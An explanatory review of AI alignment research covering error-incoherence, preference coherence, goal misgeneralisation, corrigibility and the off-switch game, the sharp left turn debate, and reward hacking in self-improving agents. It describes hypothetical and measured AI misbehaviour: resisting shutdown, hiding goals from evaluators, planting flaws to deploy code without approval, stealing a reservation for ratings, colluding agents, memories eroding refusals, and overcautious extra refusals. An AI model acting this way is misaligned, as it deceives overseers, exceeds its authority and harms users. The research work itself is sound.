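In the calculation at the start of this section, error-incoherence falls with length, from 50% after 100 steps to about 1% after 10,000, because the consistent bias accumulates faster than the noise. In the experiments it rose with length, which is some evidence against a steady pull towards one wrong result. But errors don't accumulate in a multiple-choice answer as they do in the calculation, because the model chooses one of four letters however long it reasons.

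The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest ones.

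Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow long sequences of steps reliably. It would be good news if this also held for language models, because a capable system would tend to have the right goal and pursue it imperfectly. But the training data showed the correct objective at every step, so the experiment can't show what a model learns when its training data fits several goals.

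Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 reduced inconsistency. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed about the same. Larger reasoning budgets, which developers set when they call a model, also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

### What the ratio leaves out

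A model can become safer in absolute terms while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a better model replaces an older one:

| | Error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% |
| Newer model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% |

A larger share of the newer model's error is incoherent, but its consistent error is one fifth of the older model's. If harm is proportional to consistent error, the expected harm from it has also fallen to one fifth. The incoherent share can also fall while a model gets worse, for example if the model breaks and gives the same wrong answer to every question.

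The measure also compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether a model stays consistent within a single run, which matters more for amplification over a long task. Suppose a model does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and skilfully steals money in the other. If each run is scored only as a success or a failure, error-incoherence is 99%, even though the model pursued one goal from start to finish in the run where it stole.

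Another problem is that the ratio depends on what counts as the result. Measuring only success at the true goal can make the steady pursuit of a proxy look like noise. In CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin, the agent moved to the right nearly every time. Someone who treated each level as another attempt at "get the coin" would still calculate an error-incoherence of 59%, the same as the agent's success rate, and might conclude that the agent was confused.

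### Criticism and replies

The forum writer RobertM makes several of these objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He asks why a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone, since it could still be extremely capable and dangerous. He also argues that a small network that can't follow an optimiser's path lacks ability, whereas the worry about misalignment is about what a system is inclined to do. Similarly, a model that always gets a physics test question wrong probably has a misconception, and nothing suggests that its goal is to answer wrongly.

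RobertM thinks the paper emphasised the less common results on model size. He says that in most of its experiments, consistency stayed the same or increased as models grew. For example, error-incoherence in Gemma 3 fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion below the post that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from making few errors and from making correlated errors within a single attempt, neither of which the paper had studied. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in their blog post Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

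A second reply defended the research. Its author argued that measured trends have often held from small models up to large ones, so they should predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. On this view, it would also be much better for a model to have high variance and tiny bias, because its bad behaviour would not be consistent between copies or over time. AI companies do train models to complete long tasks, but that training reduces the total error and puts little pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

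The reply is persuasive about accidents but less so about a model that hides its goal. The author says a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is true only if the researchers observe the outcome. RobertM points out that a deceptive model could behave well, apart from some random mistakes, while anyone was measuring it. Its errors in the test would then be mostly variance, and its hidden goal would not affect the result.

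Another commenter objected that good strategies are often random. A skilled poker player sometimes bluffs with a given hand and sometimes folds it, because opponents could exploit a fixed habit. Her actions over many games would show a lot of variance, but all of it helps her win.

Hägele and colleagues also exclude one important source of wrong goals. They divide bias into the model's failure to match its training objective and the objective's failure to match what people intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, so they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their results therefore don't contradict Pan and colleagues' simulations, in which larger networks exploited a faulty reward more effectively.

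The models are also from 2025, and later ones complete much longer tasks. A system that finishes a day's work must keep its errors under control throughout, even if the remaining errors are unpredictable.

### Influence without consistency

An early response to the idea, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. In the calculation with 10,000 steps, halving the consistent part of each step halves the distance towards the proxy. If the system also takes ten times as many steps, it gets five times as far as it originally did. Large organisations are a familiar example of having more influence despite being less coherent. One commenter on RobertM's post thought Google was less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more powerful.

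Developers can also reduce variance without changing the model, by having copies of it vote on each action. Suppose a model chooses the action that serves a proxy 60% of the time and the intended action otherwise. If 101 independent copies vote, the majority chooses the proxy action about 98% of the time. If the model chooses the proxy action only 40% of the time, the majority chooses it about 2% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies a proxy if the model favours it more than half the time, and suppresses it otherwise. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for many real tasks, because an agent can't undo its actions and try again. Copies could still vote before acting, though, and agents can coordinate in other ways, as they did during the Hugging Face attack.

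Real copies share the same weights and can influence one another, so they are not independent. Adding more copies to a vote doesn't average out the mistakes they share.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models directly which outcomes they preferred. They used short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair, they asked the models to choose one outcome, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

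If the choices are coherent, a utility function should be able to represent them by giving each outcome a number, with preferred outcomes getting higher numbers. Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. If two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

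The researchers found that the fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately for larger models. They also looked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

Some of the preferences were clearly not what developers intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also chose their highest-utility option more often when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues take these results as evidence that value systems emerge with scale and increasingly guide models' decisions.

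If that is right, a wrong preference in a more capable model is less likely to cancel itself out. But producing few cycles among random triples is a fairly easy test to pass. Most triples contain outcomes that differ greatly in value, and a model can rank those correctly while ranking outcomes of similar value inconsistently.

### Harder tests of the same preferences

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested those close comparisons. They turned each of 100 statements from the earlier study into seven versions, in which the feature that made the outcome attractive became steadily stronger. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

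On average the models passed this test on 59.5% of their seven-step curves, with results ranging from 10.1% for a base model with no further training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Size did not reliably help within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Curves passed, reasoning off | Curves passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
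| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made more difference than model size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning didn't always help. The GLM-4.5 hybrid model scored 79.5% without reasoning and 70.7% with it. Ajavi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on a curve counts as a failure. A model with an independent 8% chance of a reversal at each of the six steps would fail about 40% of its curves. Most models responded to the ladders in roughly the right direction, and when they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. However, a flat curve passes, so a model that rejected every version of a statement would get a perfect coherence score without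 responding to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high score may exaggerate how coherent its preferences are. It also wrote the ladders, which may have raised its score.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting instead, asking five models to make similar choices with no setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of outcomes mostly stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that trades ten lives for one in one setting might trade four, or nearly 25, in another. In a separate test of preferences between countries, the settings produced significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, and in 15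 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive.

Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this result is the opposite of what we would expect if capability simply made values more fixed. A more capable model may be better at noticing what each setting requires. Its preferences could then vary between settings but be quite stable within each one, so a long-running agent that stays in one setting might still pursue the same proxy goal throughout.

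*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work by Rozen and colleagues, who reported that the apparent consistency of models' values depends strongly on how experimenters elicit them.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Even a perfectly coherent ranking is not necessarily a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first repeated the utility measurements with seven models and could predict 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the entries.

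Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preference made no detectable difference. The models could do better, since work written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without one. They also responded to some consequences, as their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written with no sponsor when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop may be a learned reaction to harmful requests.

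This weakens the argument that coherent preferences lead to amplified goals. A model that ranks outcomes consistently but makes no extra effort to bring about the ones it prefers isn't pursuing them in the sense that matters for a learned proxy goal. But preferences can affect more than writing quality. Slama and colleagues, whose study Zhou and Ackerman discuss, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on task performance. An agent that decides which projects to fund makes choices much like the ones in these surveys, so a consistent bias could add up over thousands of decisions even if the agent never tried harder to get the outcomes it prefers.

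## Can a better understanding of the world correct a wrong goal?

Learning more about the world might improve an AI system's wrong goal, or might only make the system better at pursuing it. The system could be like either of two donors who learn that their favourite charity wastes its money. One gave to the charity only as a way to help people, so she may switch to another one. The other mainly wanted her name on the charity's wall, so the news makes no difference to her.

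### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards, because it would lack the information that people care about such things. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she points out that Google's Gemini models now have that information. She now worries about what developers train models to pursue. Developers don't know how to extract a model's information about what people want and make that the target, so they optimise for a reward model's scores instead.

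Knowledge can even make a wrong goal harder to correct. Dragan imagines a coding model that has learned to maximise how many of its code changes people deploy. If it believed that people wanted as many changes as possible, it would have no reason to hide what it was doing, and people could stop it. But if it knows that they would object, it has a reason to conceal its plans, perhaps by planting a flaw that later lets it deploy code without approval.

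Developers could ask the model what people want, and Dragan considers this promising. But the answers she has seen depend too much on how the question is asked. She asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It refused when it had to explain its answer but agreed when it could only say yes or no.

### Three goals that earn the same ratings

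Consider an assistant that earns reward in training whenever users report that they are satisfied. It could come out of training with any of these goals:

- getting satisfied reports;
- bringing about whatever its current concept of satisfaction picks out, such as a user who feels pleased with the result;
- doing what the user actually wants, with the reports as evidence of what that is.

If a user asks for a table and the restaurant has one free, all three goals lead the assistant to book it. Suppose instead that the restaurant is full and the assistant has learned how to alter the booking system. In one of Dragan's hypothetical cases, the assistant replaces someone else's reservation with the user's, and the user, who sees only a successful booking, gives it a thumbs up.

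If an assistant's goal is to get users to report that they are satisfied, learning about the booking system just gives it new ways to get those reports. Learning about people can also help it identify users who never check its work. It may also learn that users would hate what it is doing, but it would use this only to predict complaints.

An assistant with a fixed concept of satisfaction can still correct some mistakes by learning more, such as a false belief that a user likes noisy restaurants. But if it steals a reservation and the user never finds out, the user really is pleased, so the theft counts as a success. In a more extreme example from Dragan, new science lets people build glasses that make the whole world look wonderful. A reward model that learned to value the experience of happiness before such glasses existed would have had no reason to learn that they are a bad idea.

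Only the third goal gives the assistant a reason to reject the theft, because the assistant can predict that the user would object if she knew. This goal also gives it a reason to learn how reliable the reports are. Suppose 80% of its answers are sound, and users are satisfied with 90% of the sound ones. If they rarely notice faults, they may also be satisfied with 80% of the faulty ones. A report of satisfaction then raises the chance that an answer was sound from 80% to only about 82%. An assistant that discovers this should check its answers in other ways.

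Developers could test this by giving the assistant good evidence that users often regret the high ratings they gave, then checking whether its behaviour changes. An assistant that wanted only the ratings would carry on as before, unless it suspected it was being tested.

### When the world model changes

New knowledge can also remove the things that a goal refers to from an agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The agent then faces an *ontological crisis*, in which it can't evaluate any plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of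 the new model.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four places in a row. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the old model, the right end was three steps from the left end, but in the new model the right end and the place three steps from the left end are different places. De Blanc thinks it is most plausible that the agent should go to the right end, though he allows that one could just about argue for stopping a step short.

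De Blanc's method maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, and vice versa. Good mappings let each model reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the agent will see. He measures the mismatch by adding up KL divergences, and a program adjusts the mappings step by step to reduce it.

The program settled on several different answers when started from random points. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the goal carried over as hoped. It matched the new middle place to each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, it would now give that place full value and the middle place half value, though the original goal gave no place half value.

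The method preserves predictions, so it can't determine whether the designers cared about the end of the corridor or the distance from the start. The same problem could affect the assistant's concept of satisfaction. As the assistant learns more psychology, it may start to distinguish how pleased a user feels when she gives a rating from how she would judge the result a year later. If its training data never separated the two, the old concept fits both equally well.

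An agent that wants good reports avoids this problem, because its inputs are the same kind of thing whatever it comes to believe about the world. De Blanc considers defining goals over inputs for this reason, but finds it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. So a goal defined over inputs survives a change of world model most easily, but better knowledge also does the least to correct it.

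### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Knowledge helps most when the agent treats its goal as possibly wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modelled this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, a person and a robot both earn reward according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from her behaviour.

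*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If she knows what she wants and allows the action only when U is positive, then

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. Since the robot has the same goal as the person, it leaves the off switch alone.

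The advantage of waiting shrinks if people make mistakes. If the action is good with probability p, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, then acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better than acting only if

e < 1 − p.

The robot defers only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.6, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. At p = 0.99, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

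### Can a roughly right agent repair itself?

Christiano gave a more optimistic argument in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A *corrigible* agent helps people to notice and fix its mistakes, and doesn't resist changes or shutdown. He argued that an agent could be corrigible without knowing exactly what people want. Even an assistant with a rough idea of its users' preferences can tell that they want to hear about its mistakes. If it acts on this, people can correct it, and the corrections can make it more corrigible as well as more accurate. Christiano described a broad "basin of attraction", in which agents that start roughly right tend to improve.

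A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each round of correction removes half of an agent's faults, and each round of new abilities adds one. An agent that starts with ten faults has six after the first round, then four, then three, and settles near two. An agent that starts with a hundred also settles near two. But if the agent hides its faults, so that each round removes only a tenth of them, the number settles at ten. The starting number matters less than how much the agent helps with correction, though even a helpful agent always has some faults because new abilities keep adding them.

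The argument therefore depends on whether faults in the agent's helpfulness also get corrected, since such a fault can keep it from seeking correction. For example, an assistant that wrongly thinks its users want reassurance more than bad news will be less likely to report its faults, including this one. Nobody knows how close to right an agent must be to start inside Christiano's basin of attraction.

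### When deference ends

In an essay on what he called the problem of *fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky objected to relying on uncertainty. An agent that is uncertain about its goal values people as a source of information. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, asking no longer helps, even if it is still uncertain. In the off-switch example, an agent that is 60% sure an action is good might regard the person's decision as no more informative than a coin toss. Waiting is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the agent acts without waiting.

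This is harmless, and perhaps even welcome, if the agent has learned the right goal, but dangerous if the right goal was never among the possibilities it considered. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where CIRL stands for the cooperative model above, Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programming error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If every reward function that the agent considers possible implies that an action is good, it can only interpret an attempt to stop the action as a mistake. Carey argued for systems that would obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component worked correctly, even if the rest of the design contained errors.

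A mistake about how people give feedback can have the same effect. In the earlier example, users were satisfied with 80% of the assistant's faulty answers, but suppose the assistant believes the figure is 10%. A single satisfied report then raises its confidence in an answer from 80% to 97%, and satisfied reports from five separate users raise it to 99.9996%. With the correct figure, five reports would raise it to only 88%. If the answer were a plan that a supervisor wanted to stop, the assistant with the correct figure would defer to anyone who errs less than 12% of the time. The mistaken assistant would defer only to a supervisor who errs less than about four times in a million, which makes it less willing to defer than it was before it received any reports.

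Dragan draws the same distinction between missing and misleading feedback. She recommends that models keep a full range of hypotheses about what people want instead of settling on one. In her talk, she says this helps with accidental correlations. For example, a reward model might learn to score emojis highly because a few appeared in good answers, but a model that kept the full range of hypotheses could remain uncertain about whether people want more. The approach doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased, because the model will then confidently learn the wrong thing.

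Marklund and colleagues propose that an agent continually learn people's preferences from feedback and questions, and suggest that it could also learn them directly from its environment. A house of cards, for example, is evidence that someone took care over it. Carey's objection suggests that continual learning will work only if developers can also revise how the agent interprets feedback, because more data won't fix a wrong interpretation.

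### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that greater capability will tend to push AI systems away from what people want. He expects that some system will eventually start to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not extend to those fields. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. It can happen without the system rewriting itself, since humans far surpassed other animals without redesigning their brains.

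Soares's argument rests on a difference between beliefs and goals. Many training tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so capable systems should converge on similar ways of reasoning. But accurate reasoning works with almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force pulling the goal towards what people want. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training corrects the belief. A goal that fits every test but differs from the intended one elsewhere causes no such errors for training to correct.

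Soares imagines a developer that trains a system not to fool itself about bad situations and also trains it to accept shutdown. Both kinds of training appear to work. After the "sharp left turn", the system still avoids fooling itself, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because being shut down would get in the way of nearly any goal.

Soares's main evidence is a comparison with human evolution. People now understand genetic fitness, but learning about it hasn't made them want to maximise it. He doesn't count a model's ability to answer moral questions as evidence against his view, and he acknowledges that sceptics may get little further warning before it is too late. That makes his prediction difficult to test in advance.

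### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's sudden advance had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture then let humans pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no similar loss of learning to fix, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

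Pope also disputes the lesson about goals, which is based on the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another, where their goals misgeneralised. Pope argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system in two places, because each person learns throughout life from her own rewards and experiences.

Pope expects most alignment methods to keep working as capabilities improve. He lists eight alignment techniques and 11 recent capability advances, and doubts that any of the 88 possible pairs would interfere catastrophically. He does expect some interference, and urges researchers to test pairs chosen at random. But the advances he lists are fairly ordinary engineering improvements, such as better training schedules and more efficient hardware use. Even if alignment methods survived them, we would learn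 little about a system that invents new ways to act. Pope considers it riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data, because the resulting feedback loops could move the systems away from human values.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope's explanation of human progress is incomplete. Passing on ideas isn't enough, because people also have to select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians can do this for a month in a locked room, with no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. An AI system that could do the same would create new options for itself, much as humans created video games and birth control, and would then have to apply its goals to choices that nothing in training had prepared it for. He suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision.

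Pope's reply seriously weakens the case for a sudden jump that resembles human history. It does less to weaken the argument about beliefs and goals, which doesn't depend on evolution. But that argument is weaker when people keep giving feedback. A rater who marks down the stolen reservation is also part of reality, and her feedback counts against the assistant's goal. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals appears when nobody notices the theft, and a more capable assistant can make that happen more often.

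### Can a model reason its way to a different goal?

Soares treats the goal as fixed while capabilities improve. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, argues that a language-model agent may reinterpret its goal by thinking about it. He imagines a future assistant, "SuperClaude", that behaves well and has no hidden goal. To do long tasks, it has to ask why it is pursuing each step and whether a different one would better serve the larger purpose. Nothing clearly prevents it from asking the same questions about its main goal, which exists only as patterns in its weights and which it may not understand well.

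Reasoning of this kind can expose misgeneralisation without any change in the outside world. A model that considers what its values would imply if it ran the world is applying them to a case far from its training data. Herd doubts that ordinary training prevents this. Reinforcement learning penalises a model that abandons its task, but the pressure fades once the model stops doing so in training. The resulting habit of staying on task may be only just strong enough for training conditions. If the agent also has a memory, a single unusual conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards.

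One commenter replied that thinking about a goal doesn't necessarily change it. People can question why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and developers have trained models very thoroughly to follow instructions. Herd answered that hunger strikers still feel hungry, but the cause they have adopted overrides that drive. The exchange leaves open whether a model's stated goals have that much control over its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman found that models work no harder for outcomes they say they prefer, which suggests that, at least for now, stated goals often don't have that much control.

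*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* is more hopeful about agents built on language models. Because these agents store their goals in ordinary language, people can read the goals and predict what the agents will do, much as they predict one another. This helps if the written goal controls the agent. Herd worries that the agent might decide the written goal isn't what it really wants, or interpret the same words differently.

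As of September 2025, Herd could find no experiment that directly tested what happens when models reason about their main goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the larger goal behind it. Herd also describes long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. He doesn't treat such anecdotes as data, and the model may partly have been playing a role that users suggested.

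In one long conversation, he pressed Claude Opus 4.1 to examine its goals in a hypothetical future. With a lot of prompting, it produced many of the arguments in his essay. It also suggested, mostly unprompted, that it might stop its future self from reinterpreting its goals. That could preserve a good goal or a bad one, depending on when the model did it. Ajavi and colleagues found that reasoning often makes models' preferences more coherent, but that doesn't show whether reasoning corrects a wrong goal either, because a model can become more coherent by settling on one.

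## What happens when a deployed agent learns from its own results?

Herd's concern about memory applies to more than an agent's reflections on its goals. Many deployed agents keep records of what they tried and how well it worked, then use those records in later tasks. Some also build their own tools, rewrite their own instructions or train on tasks they have set themselves. All of these processes optimise for whatever the feedback measures, and that feedback might be a test result, a user's rating or another model's score.

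Suppose a customer service agent discovers that refunds lead to high ratings. If it was already trying to get high ratings, it now pursues the same goal more effectively. If it was trying to solve customers' problems and now gives refunds because they have worked before, the feedback has replaced its goal. Researchers could tell these cases apart by changing the ratings so that refunds score badly. An agent that wants high ratings should stop giving refunds as soon as it notices the change, while an agent with a habit of refunding would probably continue for a while. The agent could also lose a restraint it learned in training, such as refusing harmful requests, without gaining a new goal.

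### Learning without changing the weights

The weakest loops change only the text in the model's context. For example, an agent that writes social media posts might see how many replies each one got and revise its next draft to resemble the most successful post, which may also be the angriest. Researchers who studied such loops in 2024 called this *in-context reward hacking* and distinguished two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model keeps revising its output in response to feedback, as with the posts. In policy refinement, the feedback changes how the model approaches its task. For example, a booking agent whose payment fails might try a second card without the user's authorisation.

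*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested output refinement on essays. One language model acted as both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. The judge commented on the essay and scored it, the author revised it, and the cycle repeated. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria, and the judge's scores diverged from theirs. The paper counted this divergence as reward hacking, whereas earlier work had looked for harmful side effects. The criteria never changed, so repeated revision optimised the essays more strongly for a fixed proxy.

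Chojecki (2025) proves in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* that self-improvement should raise real performance if the combined noise in producing and judging answers is low enough. When one model does both, its judgements are about as noisy as its answers, and self-correction typically brings no lasting gain. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because the rules of Go determine the winner without error.

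In a newer test, *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changed only an agent's record of past results. The agent solved maths problems either by reasoning directly, which reduced its reward by 0.2, or by using a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised the expected reward on easy problems only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points, compared with 10 points on hard problems. In each round the agent worked on easy problems and then hard ones, with one more easy problem than in the previous round.

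Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one on pairs of good and bad answers (a method called DPO) and one by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a bonus for using the tool. The results on the hard problems were:

| Model | Tool use, no experience | Tool use, round five | Accuracy, no experience | Accuracy, round five |
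|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The agents correctly learned that the tool wasn't worth using on easy problems, but wrongly applied that lesson to hard ones. CoinRun agents made the same kind of mistake, though they picked up the misleading pattern during training rather than from experience afterwards. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 157 problems, and on a test that size chance alone can easily move a score by 4 points. The ordinary Qwen3-4B's drop in accuracy may therefore be noise, but the drops in its tool use are too large to be explained by chance.

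The version with the bonus for using the tool lost the habit of using it most completely. Training had given it a proxy, "use the tool", and experience after training weakened that proxy instead of amplifying it. The agent's goal may not have changed, though. It could still have been aiming for correct answers and wrongly concluded that it didn't need the tool to get them.

### When the feedback sets the direction

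In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, groups of eight agents based on Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude over three rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding was profitable on average only if it succeeded more than half the time.

When collusion required four agents to succeed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. After the early rounds, the agents' behaviour depended mainly on whether collusion had worked. When success required two or four colluders, collusion usually worked and became more common despite the training. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero.

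Changing the threshold sent the agents in opposite directions, which would not have happened if the loop had simply strengthened whatever inclination they started with. They did whatever brought the higher payoff. By the test for the refund agent, this looks more like a stable interest in the payoff than a new preference for colluding. On this reading, the training had hidden that interest without removing it, and the agents learned from experience when to act on it.

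A short calculation shows why such groups can move either towards or away from collusion. If each agent colludes independently 35.7% of the time, an agent that colludes has a 48% chance that at least three of the other seven do too, just below the 50% it needs. At 57.1%, the chance is 87%. The group with GRPO training therefore started near the point where luck in the first round could decide the outcome. In one of its runs, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The starting rates are rough because they seem to come from only 56 decisions, or seven groups of eight.

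Training held up better in a bargaining game, where the researchers told some agents to push a number up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, the ordinary Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly failed to push in their assigned direction, especially when their side was heavily outnumbered. When Qwen3-4B was trained with DPO, its failure rate stayed low. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but this result shows that experience doesn't always override training.

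### Memories of past success

Agents can also carry lessons from one task to another in a lasting memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that change their memory, tools, workflow or weights. It uses *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes in unintended directions, including harmful ones.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and recording useful strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fixing bugs gave the agent no reward for writing malicious code, so it seems to have lost a restraint rather than gained a goal. Replacing the strategies with an equally long but irrelevant text would show whether their content caused the change.

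A study of a GPT-4o web agent suggests that the content of memories does matter, since the agent did more of whatever its memories contained. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that memories of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to act unsafely. Memories of refusing made unsafe actions rarer, but the agent also refused more legitimate requests.

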